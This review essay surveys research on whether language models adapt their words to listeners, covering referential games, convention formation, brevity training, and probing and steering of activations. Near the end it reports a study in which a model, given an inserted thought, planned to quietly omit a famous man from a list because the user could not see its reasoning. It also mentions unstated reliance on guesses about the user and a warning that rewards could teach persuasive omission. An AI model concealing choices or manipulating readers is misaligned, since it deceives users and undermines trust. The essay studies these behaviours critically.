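Qwen was better at interpreting clues than at writing them. In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) looked for the same kind of gap in other tasks. They compared how well 14 models produced answers with how well they judged answers on three tasks, though only three of the models did the first task.

That task used German political questions that contained a false assumption, as "How old is the current king of France?" does. As a speaker, a model had to reject the assumption in its answer, and as a judge, it had to say whether an answer had done so. Mistral 7B rejected the assumption only 2% of the time on one set of questions, but more than 30% of its judgements were correct.

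In the second task, models chose between words such as "the" and "a", or "both" and "all", to fit a short story, or judged whether a finished sentence was appropriate. In the third, they supplied a missing colour to complete a logical conclusion, or judged whether a conclusion followed.

Many models, especially the smaller ones, scored higher as judges than as speakers. The largest models did not follow this pattern consistently. In the second task, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the right word but scored 14 and 18 percentage points lower as judges. With conclusions, GPT-4.1 was 28 points better at completing them than at judging them, and GPT-5 got everything right in both roles.

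A correct judgement also did not reliably predict that the model would produce a correct answer to the same item. In the second task, GPT-4o chose the right word for 64% of the items it judged correctly and for all of the items it judged incorrectly. The relationship was strongly positive for some other combinations of model and task, and absent or negative for the rest.

These results are a good reason not to infer speaking ability from judging ability, but they are weaker evidence about whether models think about listeners. In the first task, the judge's prompt stated the false assumption, while the speaker had to notice it, know that it was false and be willing to contradict the person asking. The speaker could do all of this without predicting what that person would conclude. Choosing "the sun" over "a sun" may be ordinary grammar, and completing a deduction doesn't require thinking about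 a listener.

The scores for the two roles are not always comparable. Someone guessing at random would judge half the conclusions correctly but name a suitable colour less than half the time. Some models also ignored the required format so often that their scores mean little. For example, the researchers could interpret only 5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's judgements in the logic task.

Even when a model's correct judgments closely match its good answers, the two abilities may not be linked. On one set of political questions, GPT-4o had rejected the false assumption in 97% of the cases it later judged correctly and in only 3% of those it judged incorrectly. If it was grading its own answers, as the item-by-item comparison implies, it could have produced this pattern by labeling nearly every answer a rejection. Those labels would be correct only when the answer had rejected the assumption. GPT-4o's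 similar overall scores for answering and judging fit this explanation.

Models do not always do better as listeners. In *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners in Simple Reference Resolution*, Junker, Ali and colleagues (2025) found that models which accept images had serious trouble interpreting descriptions of colour patches and grids, a task that pairs of people find straightforward. A speaker that relied on such a model to predict a person's choice would get unreliable predictions.

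### When the speaker and listener know different things

Other tests give the speaker and listener different information, so the speaker can't rely only on its own interpretation. *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication* (2024) put the speaker and listener in different places in the same scene, so an object on one's left might be on the other's right. Pairs of people succeeded 87.6% of the time, and every model did far worse, both as speaker and as listener.

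In *Flout at Your Own Risk*, VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026) divided the information among three speakers. Each of these "directors" knew what one side of a small Lego structure should look like, and a "builder" who didn't know the design had to construct it from their instructions. Everyone could see the board. Language models played all the parts and communicated in text. The structures began about 30% complete on average, and the models had 20 turns to finish them.

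A single builder who could see all three views finished with about 92% of the blocks in place. When the researchers added the directors but still let everyone see all the views, groups reached only 40% with GPT-4.1-mini and 46% with GPT-5.4-mini. Passing on instructions seems to have caused much of the difficulty, but the comparison exaggerates its effect because the single builder also received three correct moves to choose from at every step, while the groups had only a tool that estimated how much each director's suggestion would help.

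When the views were kept private, as intended, progress slowed further. GPT-4.1-mini groups added 5.8 percentage points to the structure over the whole game, and GPT-5.4-mini directors working with a GPT-4.1-mini builder added 7.9. Without the tool, these gains fell to 1.4 and 5.4 points.

The researchers argue that GPT-5.4-mini is the better pragmatic speaker. When they told the builder to consider whether each instruction was accurate, relevant and clear, its progress rose from 5.8 to 8.7 points with GPT-4.1-mini directors, but only from 7.9 to 8.4 with GPT-5.4-mini directors. GPT-5.4-mini's instructions may already have been clear enough for a builder who took them literally. With 40 games in each condition, the difference between these two improvements is weak evidence. The same builder also got further with GPT-5.4-mini's instructions when it had neither the tool nor the extra advice,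 which is stronger evidence that GPT-5.4-mini is the better speaker.

But a director may give better instructions because it understands the Lego better, as well as because it understands the builder better. VanderHoeven and colleagues found that inaccurate instructions, such as those giving the wrong colour, size or layer for a block, caused the most trouble. A director that misreads its own view will mislead the builder no matter how well it can predict the builder's response.

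The next most damaging fault was irrelevance, when a director kept asking for changes to a side that was already complete. This comes closer to a failure to track common ground, because everyone could see the finished side on the board. Long instructions also caused more failed moves when the weaker model was the builder. Giving two instructions at once made almost no difference.

Training helped here as well. The researchers collected 6,201 cases in which a builder had followed one director's instruction over another's, and trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to prefer the kind of instruction the builder had followed. After training, the model's instructions led to failed moves less often, at about the same rate as GPT-5.4-mini's. The model learned from a listener's choices without having to predict them, so it may have learned a general habit of giving usable instructions.

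*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (2025) tests models on the game Decrypto. A speaker gives hints that should let a partner, but not an interceptor, work out a secret code, much as Grice's two adults talk in front of a child. Each digit of the code stands for a keyword that the interceptor doesn't know. After giving its hints, the model must explicitly predict what the interceptor will guess. In one case, the hints were "slope", "wedding" and "fabric", and the model correctly reasoned that someone without the keywords would probably be guessing at random.

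An experimenter who measures how a model predicts a listener separately from how it chooses words for one could check whether the model's hints change when its prediction does. In the first round, the model has little reason to change its hints, since almost any hint is safe from an interceptor who knows nothing about the keywords. The choice becomes harder in later rounds, as the earlier hints start to give the keywords away.

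## Repeated games and adaptation to a particular partner

The history of a Decrypto game helps the interceptor, but in most conversations history helps the partner, because people who have already talked about something can refer to it again in fewer words. *Talk Less, Interact Better* (Hua and Artzi, 2024) gives the example of a patient at home who first asks a nurse for the back-pain medicine in the small blue bottle, and a week later just asks for "back meds". A new nurse might not know which bottle that was. Using the short label only with someone who will understand it is a form of audience design.

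### How people shorten their descriptions

Psychologists study how partners adapt to each other with tangrams, abstract figures made of simple geometric shapes that have no obvious names. One player describes a figure, the other picks it out, and the same figures come up repeatedly. A player might start with "the one that looks like an orange dinosaur" and soon say only "the dinosaur". The psychologists Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark call such an agreement a conceptual pact. It is temporary and specific to the pair, who can renegotiate it. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar game with pictures of baskets. One pair of people settled on "scary rodent" for a basket, and another player referred to "the one we worked hard on last time", which only that player's partner could have understood.

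Psychologists disagree about how much people adapt to a partner by keeping track of what that partner knows. Wu and Cai (2026) review the evidence in *A model of rational interlocutors*. On one influential account, partners converge on the same words mostly through priming, in which hearing or using a word makes it easier to use again. In this view, modelling the partner's mind takes extra effort, and people resort to it when priming fails. Boaz Keysar's work similarly suggests that speakers sometimes plan what to say entirely from their own point of view.

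Other findings are hard to explain by priming alone. When people described postcards of New York, they used place names alone once they believed their listener was a fellow New Yorker, and fuller descriptions otherwise. People also reused a computer's words more when a start-up screen presented it as basic rather than advanced. Both systems behaved identically, so the difference must have come from what people believed about the computer.

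Both accounts are probably right some of the time. This complicates comparing people with language models, because a self-centred speaker and a considerate one behave alike as long as the partner stays the same. Someone who says "the dinosaur" only because she said it last time will still be understood, since her partner heard it then too.

### Understanding short labels without producing them

Hua and Artzi tested five models that accept images, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on sets of four similar photographs. Each photograph came up six times. When the instructions did not mention efficiency, GPT-4, Claude and Gemini wrote longer messages as the game went on. The two weaker models mostly repeated their first message for each photograph.

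The researchers then told the models to give no more information than the listener needed, and to think about how that might change during the game. GPT-4 and Claude shortened their messages but kept switching to new words, so the listener had to interpret each message from scratch. The three stronger models resembled people only when told both to shorten their messages and to reuse words from earlier ones.

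The models did better as listeners. GPT-4 and Claude eventually identified every picture from messages that people had written to each other, as long as each picture kept the same letter throughout. Without the history of the game, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 83.8% as the human messages became shorter. The history helped, but a model could have used it without looking at the pictures, by finding an earlier message with the same words and repeating its letter. When the researchers reshuffled the pictures every turn, GPT-4 improved only slightly over the game.

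Tan, Prystawski and colleagues (2025), in *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, tested whether it matters whose history a model is given. They gave four open models messages from games with 12 tangrams. The models were about 80% accurate with earlier turns from the same game, but only 30% to 50% accurate with earlier turns from other people's games. Accuracy was also low when the history came from the same game but left out the earlier mentions of the figure in question.

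So these models can use labels specific to one group of players. They could again do this by looking up an earlier use of the label, because the history included the correct answers. A speaker can't rely on lookup alone, because she has to realise that her partner will be able to look up the label.

### Taking the shared history away

Two strangers who describe the same figure will use some of the same words, so overlap between partners is weak evidence of a pact unless we know how much their words would have overlapped anyway. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) measured this baseline with a control that earlier studies of language models lacked.

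They compared recordings of people playing a tangram game with games in which GPT-5 played against a copy of itself. Both players saw a board of 20 coloured pieces. One described a highlighted piece, and the other could ask questions before guessing. The players gained a point and swapped roles after a correct guess, and lost two points after a wrong one. GPT-5 couldn't click on a piece, so each piece had a two-letter tag, which the players were not allowed to mention until the guess.

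| | Human pairs | GPT-5 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 42 | 45 |
| Rounds | 3,288 | 905 |
| Successful rounds | 99.8% | 95.0% |
| Describer's words, first time a piece came up | 29.0 | 71.7 |
| Describer's words, second time | 15.3 | 69.1 |

GPT-5 usually succeeded, but by describing everything in full. One of its descriptions was "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch", where people used labels like "the batman". People shortened their descriptions by 47% the second time a piece came up, while GPT-5 shortened its descriptions by less than 4%. GPT-5 also failed more often later in the game, when it had the most history to draw on.

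As a control, Wang and colleagues made artificial pairs by combining a round from one real pair with a round from another in which the players were describing the same figure at about the same stage of the game. Both players in an artificial pair had practice with the figure, but not with each other. The overlap in wording should disappear in these pairs if it comes from partners' shared history, and remain if it comes from the figure itself or from the players' usual way of talking.

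Among people, about one in five turns in the real pairs contained a label that both partners used. Such labels were rare in the artificial pairs, and 13 of the 21 had none. With GPT-5, about 98% of turns contained shared wording in both the real and the artificial pairs, so a copy of GPT-5 that had never played with a given partner would have used much the same words.

This is good evidence that overlap between models doesn't show a pact, but weaker evidence that shared history made no difference to GPT-5. Its turns were about eight times as long as people's, so nearly every turn was bound to contain some shared wording, and history could hardly raise a score that was already 98%. When Wang and colleagues instead tracked how much shared wording the players produced over time, the real GPT-5 pairs produced slightly more than the artificial ones in the middle of the game. They accept that history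 may contribute marginally.

The size of the human difference is also uncertain, because real human pairs played 78 rounds on average, while the artificial pairs contained about 10 and so had fewer chances to repeat an expression. The control can show that people's labels depend on their history together, but not whether they chose those labels by thinking about their partner, since a speaker who simply repeats herself would also pass it.

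The evidence is also limited because Wang and colleagues tested only one model, paired with itself, on boards from a single human session. Every GPT-5 game ended early because the program stopped play as soon as a describer mentioned a tag. A given piece therefore came up only 1.7 times per game on average, compared with 3.9 times for people, which left little time to develop a label. But people used fewer words by the second mention of a piece and GPT-5 did not, which partly answers this objection.

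### When the partner is a person

GPT-5 did benefit from history in a different version of the game. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), pairs described ten tangrams five times each, taking turns as describer. Pairs of GPT-5 models identified 56% of the tangrams the first time and 99% by the fourth, while human pairs went from 81% to 93%. People's messages shrank from 20 words to 6, but GPT-5's barely changed, from 58 words to 56.

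The two studies may conflict less than they appear to. GPT-5 used more reasoning in Wang and colleagues' game and nearly always succeeded from the start, so using the interaction history could improve its results only slightly. In Jones and colleagues' game, the first descriptions often failed, and the players learned the right answer after every turn. GPT-5 apparently learned which description went with which figure and had no reason to shorten the descriptions.

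Mixed pairs of a person and GPT-5 did much worse than pairs of two people or two GPT-5s. Their accuracy rose from 54% to only about 70% by the end, with messages of around 30 words. People tended to say what a figure looked like, such as an ice skater, whereas GPT-5 tended to list its shapes. Jones and colleagues also found that people kept closer to their earlier wording when it had worked than when it had failed, as did GPT-5 when its partner was another GPT-5. They found no reliable difference when GPT-5 was describing figures to a person. This is a more direct failure to adapt than wordiness, because GPT-5 had the person's mistakes in its context and should have been able to work out which descriptions to change.

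In a second experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 to use comparisons, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. The mixed pairs' messages became as short as those of human pairs, and GPT-5 began to favour wording that had worked. Accuracy improved but remained well below that of human pairs. When two copies of GPT-5 played together with the same instructions, their messages were short and their accuracy was high. GPT-5's labels were evidently clearer to another GPT-5 than to people, much as Qwen's clues in the Wavelength study worked better for Qwen than for human listeners.

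Zeng and colleagues found a worse result with GPT-5.2 in a game where players matched 12 baskets in each of four rounds and could type freely to each other. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy began at 85% and fell by about 15 percentage points a round. The model kept adding new words to descriptions that had already worked. Some people who asked it to clarify seemed to give up.

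This was not purely a failure to adapt to the listener, because GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. The researchers had also turned its reasoning off to keep the conversation moving. In a few follow-up games between two copies of GPT-5.2 with reasoning on, accuracy held up much better, but it still didn't rise steadily and the descriptions stayed long.

### Missing ability or missing incentive

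People have a reason to shorten their descriptions, since talking takes time and effort. Hua and Artzi suggest that models don't shorten theirs because they lack this incentive. If so, models might still be able to shorten their descriptions.

*Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* supports this up to a point. It tested pairs of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 models, each matched with its own kind, on the baskets over five rounds, with all the earlier pictures kept in view. When the instructions only asked the models to be "informative but concise", the GPT-5.2 pairs averaged 1,251 words a round and the GPT-5.5 pairs averaged 710. More forceful instructions to track earlier descriptions and shorten them reduced these averages by 63% and 76%, respectively. GPT-5.5 ended up using labels such as "rect picnic" and still matched 97.5% of the baskets, though GPT-5.2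 lost some accuracy by the last round.

The models could therefore produce short, stable labels, but when asked only to be concise, they didn't infer that a shared history let them use such labels. The two sets of instructions also differed in other ways, such as the format of the answers, so the instruction to shorten may not explain the whole difference in results. Because each model played only with itself, the experiment provides little evidence about whether a person would have understood "rect picnic".

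Training offers a better test because it can supply the incentive without specifying what to do in each round. Researchers have tried both imitation-based and reward-based training.

In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) trained two small models, Gemma and Llama, to imitate how people refer to something more briefly after its first mention. They searched 2,000 television scripts for things that a character mentions at length and someone later mentions more briefly, then trained the models to prefer the long version for first mentions and the short version for later ones. The models then played a game that required them to describe everyday objects without naming them. Over six repetitions, Gemma shortened its messages by 26%, from 42 characters to 31, and Llama by 14%. Their accuracy improved as the game went on.

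People got down to about 17 characters, but that figure excludes 35.5% of the human speakers, who kept changing their wording and did not form stable labels. Hua and colleagues think these participants misread the instructions as requiring a new description each time. That may be right, but it means the models were compared only with people who adapted.

Hua and colleagues also acknowledge that their models have no awareness of cost or benefit and have only learned the patterns in the data better. The models learned in training that later mentions are usually shorter, and a model can follow that pattern without accounting for whether a particular listener will understand.

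*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) used reward to train a speaker model in many simulated games. At every stage of a game, the speaker wrote four descriptions of a picture, and a listener model guessed the picture from each. The researchers then trained the speaker to prefer the shortest description that had worked over any that were longer or had failed. They used no human examples of labels getting shorter.

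They then tested the trained speaker, a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, with human listeners. In games with photographs, its messages became 41% shorter over a game while its success rate rose by 16%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By the last repetition, people also responded faster to its messages than to the comparison models' messages. In one game, the speaker stopped mentioning kites because two of the pictures had kites.

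Both parts of the reward were necessary. A speaker rewarded only for success was accurate, but its messages were long and grew by 7% during the game. When a speaker was rewarded only for brevity, a model listener did little better than guessing.

Training always compared descriptions of the same picture at the same point in a game, so it never rewarded a message for being shorter than the one before it. The speaker became briefer over time because short messages were more likely to work once the listener had seen the earlier ones. This is the strongest evidence that what was missing, at least for brevity, was an incentive. It also shows that a speaker trained on a simulated listener can become clearer to people, which did not always happen in the single-turn experiments.

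Models probably did not have the whole ability all along. When Jones and colleagues explicitly told GPT-5 to be brief, people still misunderstood it more often than they misunderstood each other. Choosing a few words that will work for someone who sees the figures differently is harder than just being brief. Vaduguru and colleagues' speaker may have learned some of this skill through the reward, which also gave it an incentive to try.

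It is also unclear whether the trained speaker adapts to a particular person. It may have learned a general rule that a few distinctive words are enough once a picture has come up before. Each of its games had the same listener throughout, so following that rule would look the same as keeping track of the listener. Replacing the listener halfway through a game would distinguish the two. A speaker that tracked common ground would go back to a full description for the new listener, while one that followed the rule would keep saying "the dinosaur".

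Vaduguru and colleagues warn that the same kind of training could have worse effects outside games. A model that recommends products might learn to persuade people quickly by leaving out important information. If success meant a sale instead of a correct guess, rewarding brevity and success would favour omissions that helped make the sale.

### Speakers with a built-in listener

Researchers gave some older systems an explicit model of a particular listener, making it possible to see what that knowledge adds. *Speaking the Language of Your Listener* (2023) describes a neural network speaker trained on five kinds of scene, such as food, vehicles and house interiors. Its listeners were also neural networks, each trained on only one kind. The speaker had to describe one of six similar photographs, sometimes of a kind the listener had not been trained on.

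Before speaking, the system ran its planned description through a simulator, a separate network trained to predict which photograph the listener would choose. If the simulator predicted a mistake, the system adjusted the speaker's internal state and produced a new description, repeating this until the simulator predicted success or the system ran out of attempts. The researchers compared a simulator of the actual listener with a simulator of a listener who knew everything the speaker knew.

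| What the speaker consulted | Correct choices, familiar scenes | Correct choices, unfamiliar scenes |
|---|---|---|
| No simulator | 52.3% | 19.1% |
| Simulator of a listener with the speaker's knowledge | 65.1% | 19.1% |
| Simulator of the actual listener | 71.8% | 26.7% |

Guessing would score 16.7%. Imagining a listener like itself helped the speaker with familiar scenes, but only a model of the actual listener helped with unfamiliar ones. This is close to the test proposed earlier, of changing the listener while keeping the facts the same. The system's choice of words did depend on its prediction about the listener. For example, it described a pink food truck as "pink donuts" to a listener that knew only about food.

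The gain on unfamiliar scenes was modest, and many of the adapted descriptions were not good English. One description of a salad read "must bookshelves in the salad?" The listener's knowledge covered indoor scenes, so it included the word "bookshelves", but the description would confuse a person.

*Know your audience* (Singh, Saxe and colleagues, 2022) trained a speaker to be understood by one listener but not another, as in Grice's example of two adults talking in front of a child. The speaker was rewarded when the first listener picked the right picture and the second did not. Both listeners were copies of the same network, but the second saw altered pictures. When the second listener saw the pictures in black and white, the speaker learned to mention only colours, shortening "the yellow jacket with a black hood" to "yellow". When the second listener saw only the top right corner of each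 picture, the speaker described things elsewhere in it.

The speaker had no information about how the listeners differed and no separate simulator. It learned the difference by trial and error over thousands of rounds of training, which produced a fixed policy for that pair of listeners. With ordinary photographs, its messages ended up informing the first listener less well than at the start, because colour alone is often not enough to identify a picture. Training still favoured this policy because the second listener lost even more. A system can thus learn to exploit gaps in one listener's knowledge without being able to infer a new listener's gaps during a conversation.

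### Explaining things to experts and beginners

Fitting an explanation to someone's expertise is probably the most useful form of this skill for a chatbot. *Speaking the Language of Your Listener* has this aim, and gives the example of a physics teacher who explains an early model of the atom by comparing it to a plum pudding. But the type of listener was known in advance, both for its speaker and for the models in CogToM that chose among descriptions for different readers.

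A teacher usually has to work out what a learner knows. People seem to use whatever clues they have, and Wu and Cai describe several ways speakers adjust. When parents tell a story from a picture book, they use more explicit expressions with younger children, such as "the boy" instead of "he". Adults do the same for someone who is learning the language. In a picture-matching task, pairs made up of a native and a non-native speaker used nearly twice as many words as pairs of native speakers.

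These adjustments often involve saying more, so brevity is a poor general measure of audience design. A model that has learned to shorten every description it repeats would do well in a tangram game but could be a bad teacher. Hua and colleagues make the related point that a speaker may need to return to a longer description when the listener looks confused.

A fair test of whether a model adapts to what a person knows would have two people ask it the same question, after earlier messages that suggest different levels of knowledge without stating them, and then check whether each person understood the answer. Using simpler words for the beginner wouldn't be enough evidence, because the model might only be matching each person's writing style. Researchers would need to examine the model's internal activations to learn whether it estimates the user's knowledge at all, and whether changing that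 estimate changes the explanation.

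## Evidence from inside the models

Some researchers have looked at the computation inside models because behaviour alone can't show whether a model predicts its listener. A habit formed over enough varied conversations could produce the same words. Comparing a model's behaviour as a speaker and as a listener doesn't settle this either. In *Assertion and Belief*, most models, when interpreting a certain sentence, considered different situations from those in which they would have said it. This mismatch, like those that Sieker and Zarrieß found between judging and answering, suggests that the models didn't use their own abilities as listeners when they spoke, but they might have predicted listeners in some other way.

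### Reading activations and changing them

A language model converts each word or word fragment into a long list of numbers. Its layers then revise the list one after another, partly using the lists for other words in the text. The list at a given layer and position is called an activation. *PatchLens* (2026) distinguishes methods that only read activations, which show what information a model represents, from methods that change activations and measure the effect on the output, which show what information it uses.

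A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from activations. Most probes multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. If a probe works on new examples, the activations contain the information in an accessible form, but the model may never use it.

Steering changes the activations while the model is running:

h′ = h + α × v

Here h is the original activation, v is a direction (a list of numbers of the same length) and α is the strength of the push. Researchers often calculate v as the difference between the average activations for two kinds of text, such as beginners' and experts' messages. If the output then changes as expected, the direction has a causal effect. But a hard enough push in almost any direction will change the output somehow, so a good experiment also includes random directions of the same size.

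Steering along the direction that lets a probe read a concept best can fail, because that direction may include background variation that helps the probe but has no influence on the concept. Similarly, someone listening for rain through a microphone beside a road could hear it more clearly by subtracting the sound from a second microphone that picks up only traffic, even though changing the traffic would have no effect on the rain.

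Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions, from one that corrects for background variation to the plain difference between averages. They set the steering strength for each direction so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference than the best direction for probing was in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. So if steering along a probe's direction has no effect, the model may still be using the information the probe detects.

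### What the sender wanted

*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) used both methods to test whether models register why someone has written to them. Each message presented something the sender had made, such as a birdhouse. The messages came in pairs that ended with the same words, but before those words, the sender expressed pride in the object in one message and asked for blunt criticism in the other. A probe then read the activation just before the model replied.

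In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe at the best layer identified what the sender wanted every time, even when Kwon tested it on phrasings not used in training. A classifier that only counted words was right 48% of the time, no better than guessing. The probe was also perfect in five other models. It scored 99% in versions of two models from before instruction tuning, which fits the evidence that models learn much of their pragmatic ability from text alone.

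Kwon then removed the stated preferences. Instead, the sender might mention that the object was a birthday present for their mother, suggesting they wanted appreciation, or that it was going in a portfolio, suggesting they wanted scrutiny. The probe was right 87% to 95% of the time across the six models. Predictions from word counts alone were right 65% of the time, so the warmer vocabulary of the birthday messages could explain some of the probe's accuracy. But a probe trained only on warm messages identified the sender's intent in neutral ones 63% to 83% of the time.

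Qwen often failed to act on this information. When senders only wanted recognition, it respected that wish in 65% of its replies and offered feedback in the rest. Steering raised the figure to 98%, and telling the model what the sender wanted raised it to 93%. A vaguer instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45%. The automatic scoring agreed with the majority of three human raters on 88% of a sample. Two other models had a similar gap, while the remaining three respected the sender's wish 82% to 93% of the time without help.

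It is less clear what the steering changed. None of 48 random directions had as large an effect in either of the two models Kwon checked. But the same steering suppressed feedback that senders had asked for. In two Qwen models, the share of replies to such requests that contained feedback fell from 77% to 7% and from 80% to 12%. Kwon interprets this as the steered intent overriding the request, and notes that the steering direction is nearly unrelated to one that predicts whether a reply will contain feedback. However, Sadeghi and Becker found that the direction that best predicts a behaviour need not be the one that changes it, so the steering may simply have made the models less likely to give feedback.

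Steering also failed for another kind of intent. The probe correctly identified whether someone describing a difficulty wanted support or practical help 71% to 86% of the time, but in the two models Kwon steered, the learned direction changed the replies about as much as random directions.

All of this evidence, including Kwon's probe, concerns what a model infers about the person writing to it. It doesn't show whether the model predicts how that person will read its reply. A model might correctly infer that someone wants their birdhouse admired and still not foresee that "It looks very sturdy" will suggest that it is ugly.

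### Who the user is

A speaker can better predict how a listener will interpret her words if she knows something about him. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked inside a language model for estimates of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They had language models role-play conversations with users who had particular attributes, then trained probes to predict those attributes from the activations of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as it processed the conversations. The best probes were 94% to 98% accurate on conversations not used to train them.

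Garg (2026) reanalysed these results in *How High Is 0.6?* and found that the wording alone predicted the attributes almost as well. A classifier given only short sequences from the text, and no activations, was 92% to 98% accurate. The role-play instructions required conversations that reflected the user's attribute, so the text itself revealed that attribute.

This doesn't show that Llama 2 has no model of the user. The wording-only classifier was already so accurate that the probes would have scored about the same either way. Garg concludes that the accuracies "can neither establish nor rule out" that Llama 2 represents these attributes. The same check supported some other well-known findings. For example, probes trained to tell true from false comparisons of numbers were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish translations, while a text classifier trained on the same comparisons did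 no better than chance on those statements.

Chen and colleagues also steered the model, which Garg's reanalysis does not test. For each attribute, they asked 30 questions and generated two answers to each, pushing the model's activations towards contrasting kinds of user. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the users 93% to 100% of the time. In one case, the model offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii before steering, but claimed that there were no direct flights after a push towards low socioeconomic status.

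Pushing the model's activations towards a particular kind of user changes the content of its answers as well as their tone. This doesn't show whether the model relies on the same information in ordinary conversation. A push towards "little schooling" might also make simple words more likely without changing any estimate of what the reader will understand.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, dealt with part of this problem by defining the user model as whatever the model believes about the user. They gave three models about 58,000 conversations and prompts, nearly half of them from real chats, and asked multiple-choice questions about each user. They then trained a method that compresses the model's activation into 128 numbers and inserts them into a second copy of the model, which had not been given the conversation. The training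 rewarded the method when the copy gave the same answers about the user as the original.

Editing these numbers changed the model's beliefs much more effectively than ordinary steering. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the edits changed 78% of the answers about the targeted attribute, compared with 21% for ordinary steering and 13% for random directions, but they also changed 37% of the answers about other attributes. They affected what the model wrote as well, including which films it recommended and how readily it refused requests.

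Holmov and colleagues also confirmed that results from artificial conversations can be misleading. They trained probes on messages in which users announced their attributes. On a scale where 1 is perfect, these probes scored 0.99 on similar messages in the Llama model but only 0.43 on natural conversations.

Together, the editing experiments are fairly good evidence that models estimate attributes of their users and that these estimates can affect their answers. But an attribute such as education is only part of what goes into a prediction about a listener. Whether "some students passed" misleads a parent depends much more on whether the parent has seen the results than on the parent's education.

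Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, probed for something closer to a listener's reaction. A small Llama model read conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to give to charity, and a probe estimated from the model's activations whether the attempt was succeeding. In one conversation, the estimate fell sharply when the listener refused but rose again at a cheerful goodbye, apparently because the probe misclassified the goodbye as agreement. The Llama model was not one of the speakers, and it had already read the listener's replies. To find a speaker's prediction of the listener's reaction, researchers would have to probe the persuader itself before the listener responds.

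### How a model tracks characters' beliefs

The most detailed account of a mechanism comes from *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025), which studied how models track what characters in a story know. The models read simple stories about two people working in a restaurant. For example, Bob fills one opaque container with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. The model has to say what Carla believes is in her container.

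Prakash and colleagues propose that, as the model reads, it gives each character, container and drink a tag that records whether it came first or second. It stores the tags for Carla and her container alongside the drink she poured. When the question arrives, the model uses those tags to find the tag for the right drink, "second", and then uses that tag to retrieve the word "coffee". The researchers call these retrievals lookbacks. Storing information this way is useful because the model processes the story before it has the question.

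To test this, the researchers ran the model on two stories and copied activations from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching. In the second story, Carla came first and poured tea. They copied the activation at the last position before the answer from this run into the same place in the original run. When the activation came from the final layers, the model answered "tea", so it had already retrieved the word by then. When it came from somewhat earlier layers, the model answered "beer".

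Beer is the wrong answer in both stories, but the proposed mechanism predicts it. At that stage, the activation held only the tag "first", and the first drink in the original story was beer. A model that had only learned which words tend to go together would be unlikely to make this mistake.

The researchers used the same technique to study cases where one character can see another. If Carla can't see Bob, the correct answer about what she thinks is in his container is "unknown". When they copied in the activations for a sentence stating that she could see him, the model named his drink instead. The information affected the answer through the sentence about who could see whom in earlier layers, and through the question in later layers. This suggests that the model looks back at that sentence to update its record of what Carla knows.

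This is strong causal evidence about a narrow task. Each experiment used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly, so the results explain how models succeed on simple stories but not why they fail on harder ones. The mechanism also resembles record-keeping more than the simulation of a mind. In this respect it is similar to the simple program that answered You and colleagues' nested questions from a list of who knew what.

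Aya could tell from such a record alone that Bo left before hearing about the drinks. But in the restaurant stories, the question specifies whose belief the model has to look up. Aya has to look up Bo's belief without being asked, and then work out how he will interpret what she writes.

### Reasoning on the page

Models' chains of thought sometimes read like a speaker considering a listener. *On the Same Wavelength?* gives an example from Qwen3 32B, which needed a clue for 70 on a scale from colourless to colourful. Its candidates included "sunset", "tropical fish" and "marigold". It rejected "gray" and "concrete" because people would place them near 0, and "neon" and "stained glass" because they would be close to 100. This is much like the RSA speaker's comparison of alternatives, and the researchers found that the model often reasoned this way.

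The model's final clue, "sunrise", was not on its list. The list may have led it to a similar word, but the model never wrote down where "sunrise" would fall on the scale. It also placed words on the scale without mentioning the guesser, so it may have been using its own associations instead of predicting the guesser's.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes more explicit predictions about a reader. The researchers inserted a thought into a model's reasoning, worded as if it were the model's own decision. In two samples, the model then planned how to leave a famous man out of a list. In one, it reasoned that the list would look like an ordinary selection because the user couldn't see its thoughts. In the other, it planned to give him an "honorable mention" to soften the exclusion.

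Here the model wrote a prediction of what the reader would conclude and chose its presentation accordingly, which is much of what manipulation with foresight requires. However, the researchers had supplied the motive, and two samples can't show how often a model would reason this way. The model might also have chosen the same presentation without writing the prediction first.

A model's visible reasoning is also an incomplete record of what influences its behaviour. Zhong and colleagues, cited by Holmov and colleagues, found that leading models changed their behaviour according to who they thought the user was but rarely mentioned it.

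### The missing experiment

None of these studies locates a model's prediction of what a listener will infer from its words, alters that prediction, and checks whether the model's wording changes. The Wavelength study explicitly leaves the internal workings of its models to future work.

Such an experiment could use the exam that everyone passed. The model would have to send a parent one of two true sentences, "Some students passed" or "The results have arrived". Neither reveals that everyone passed, but the first suggests to a parent who hasn't seen the results that somebody failed.

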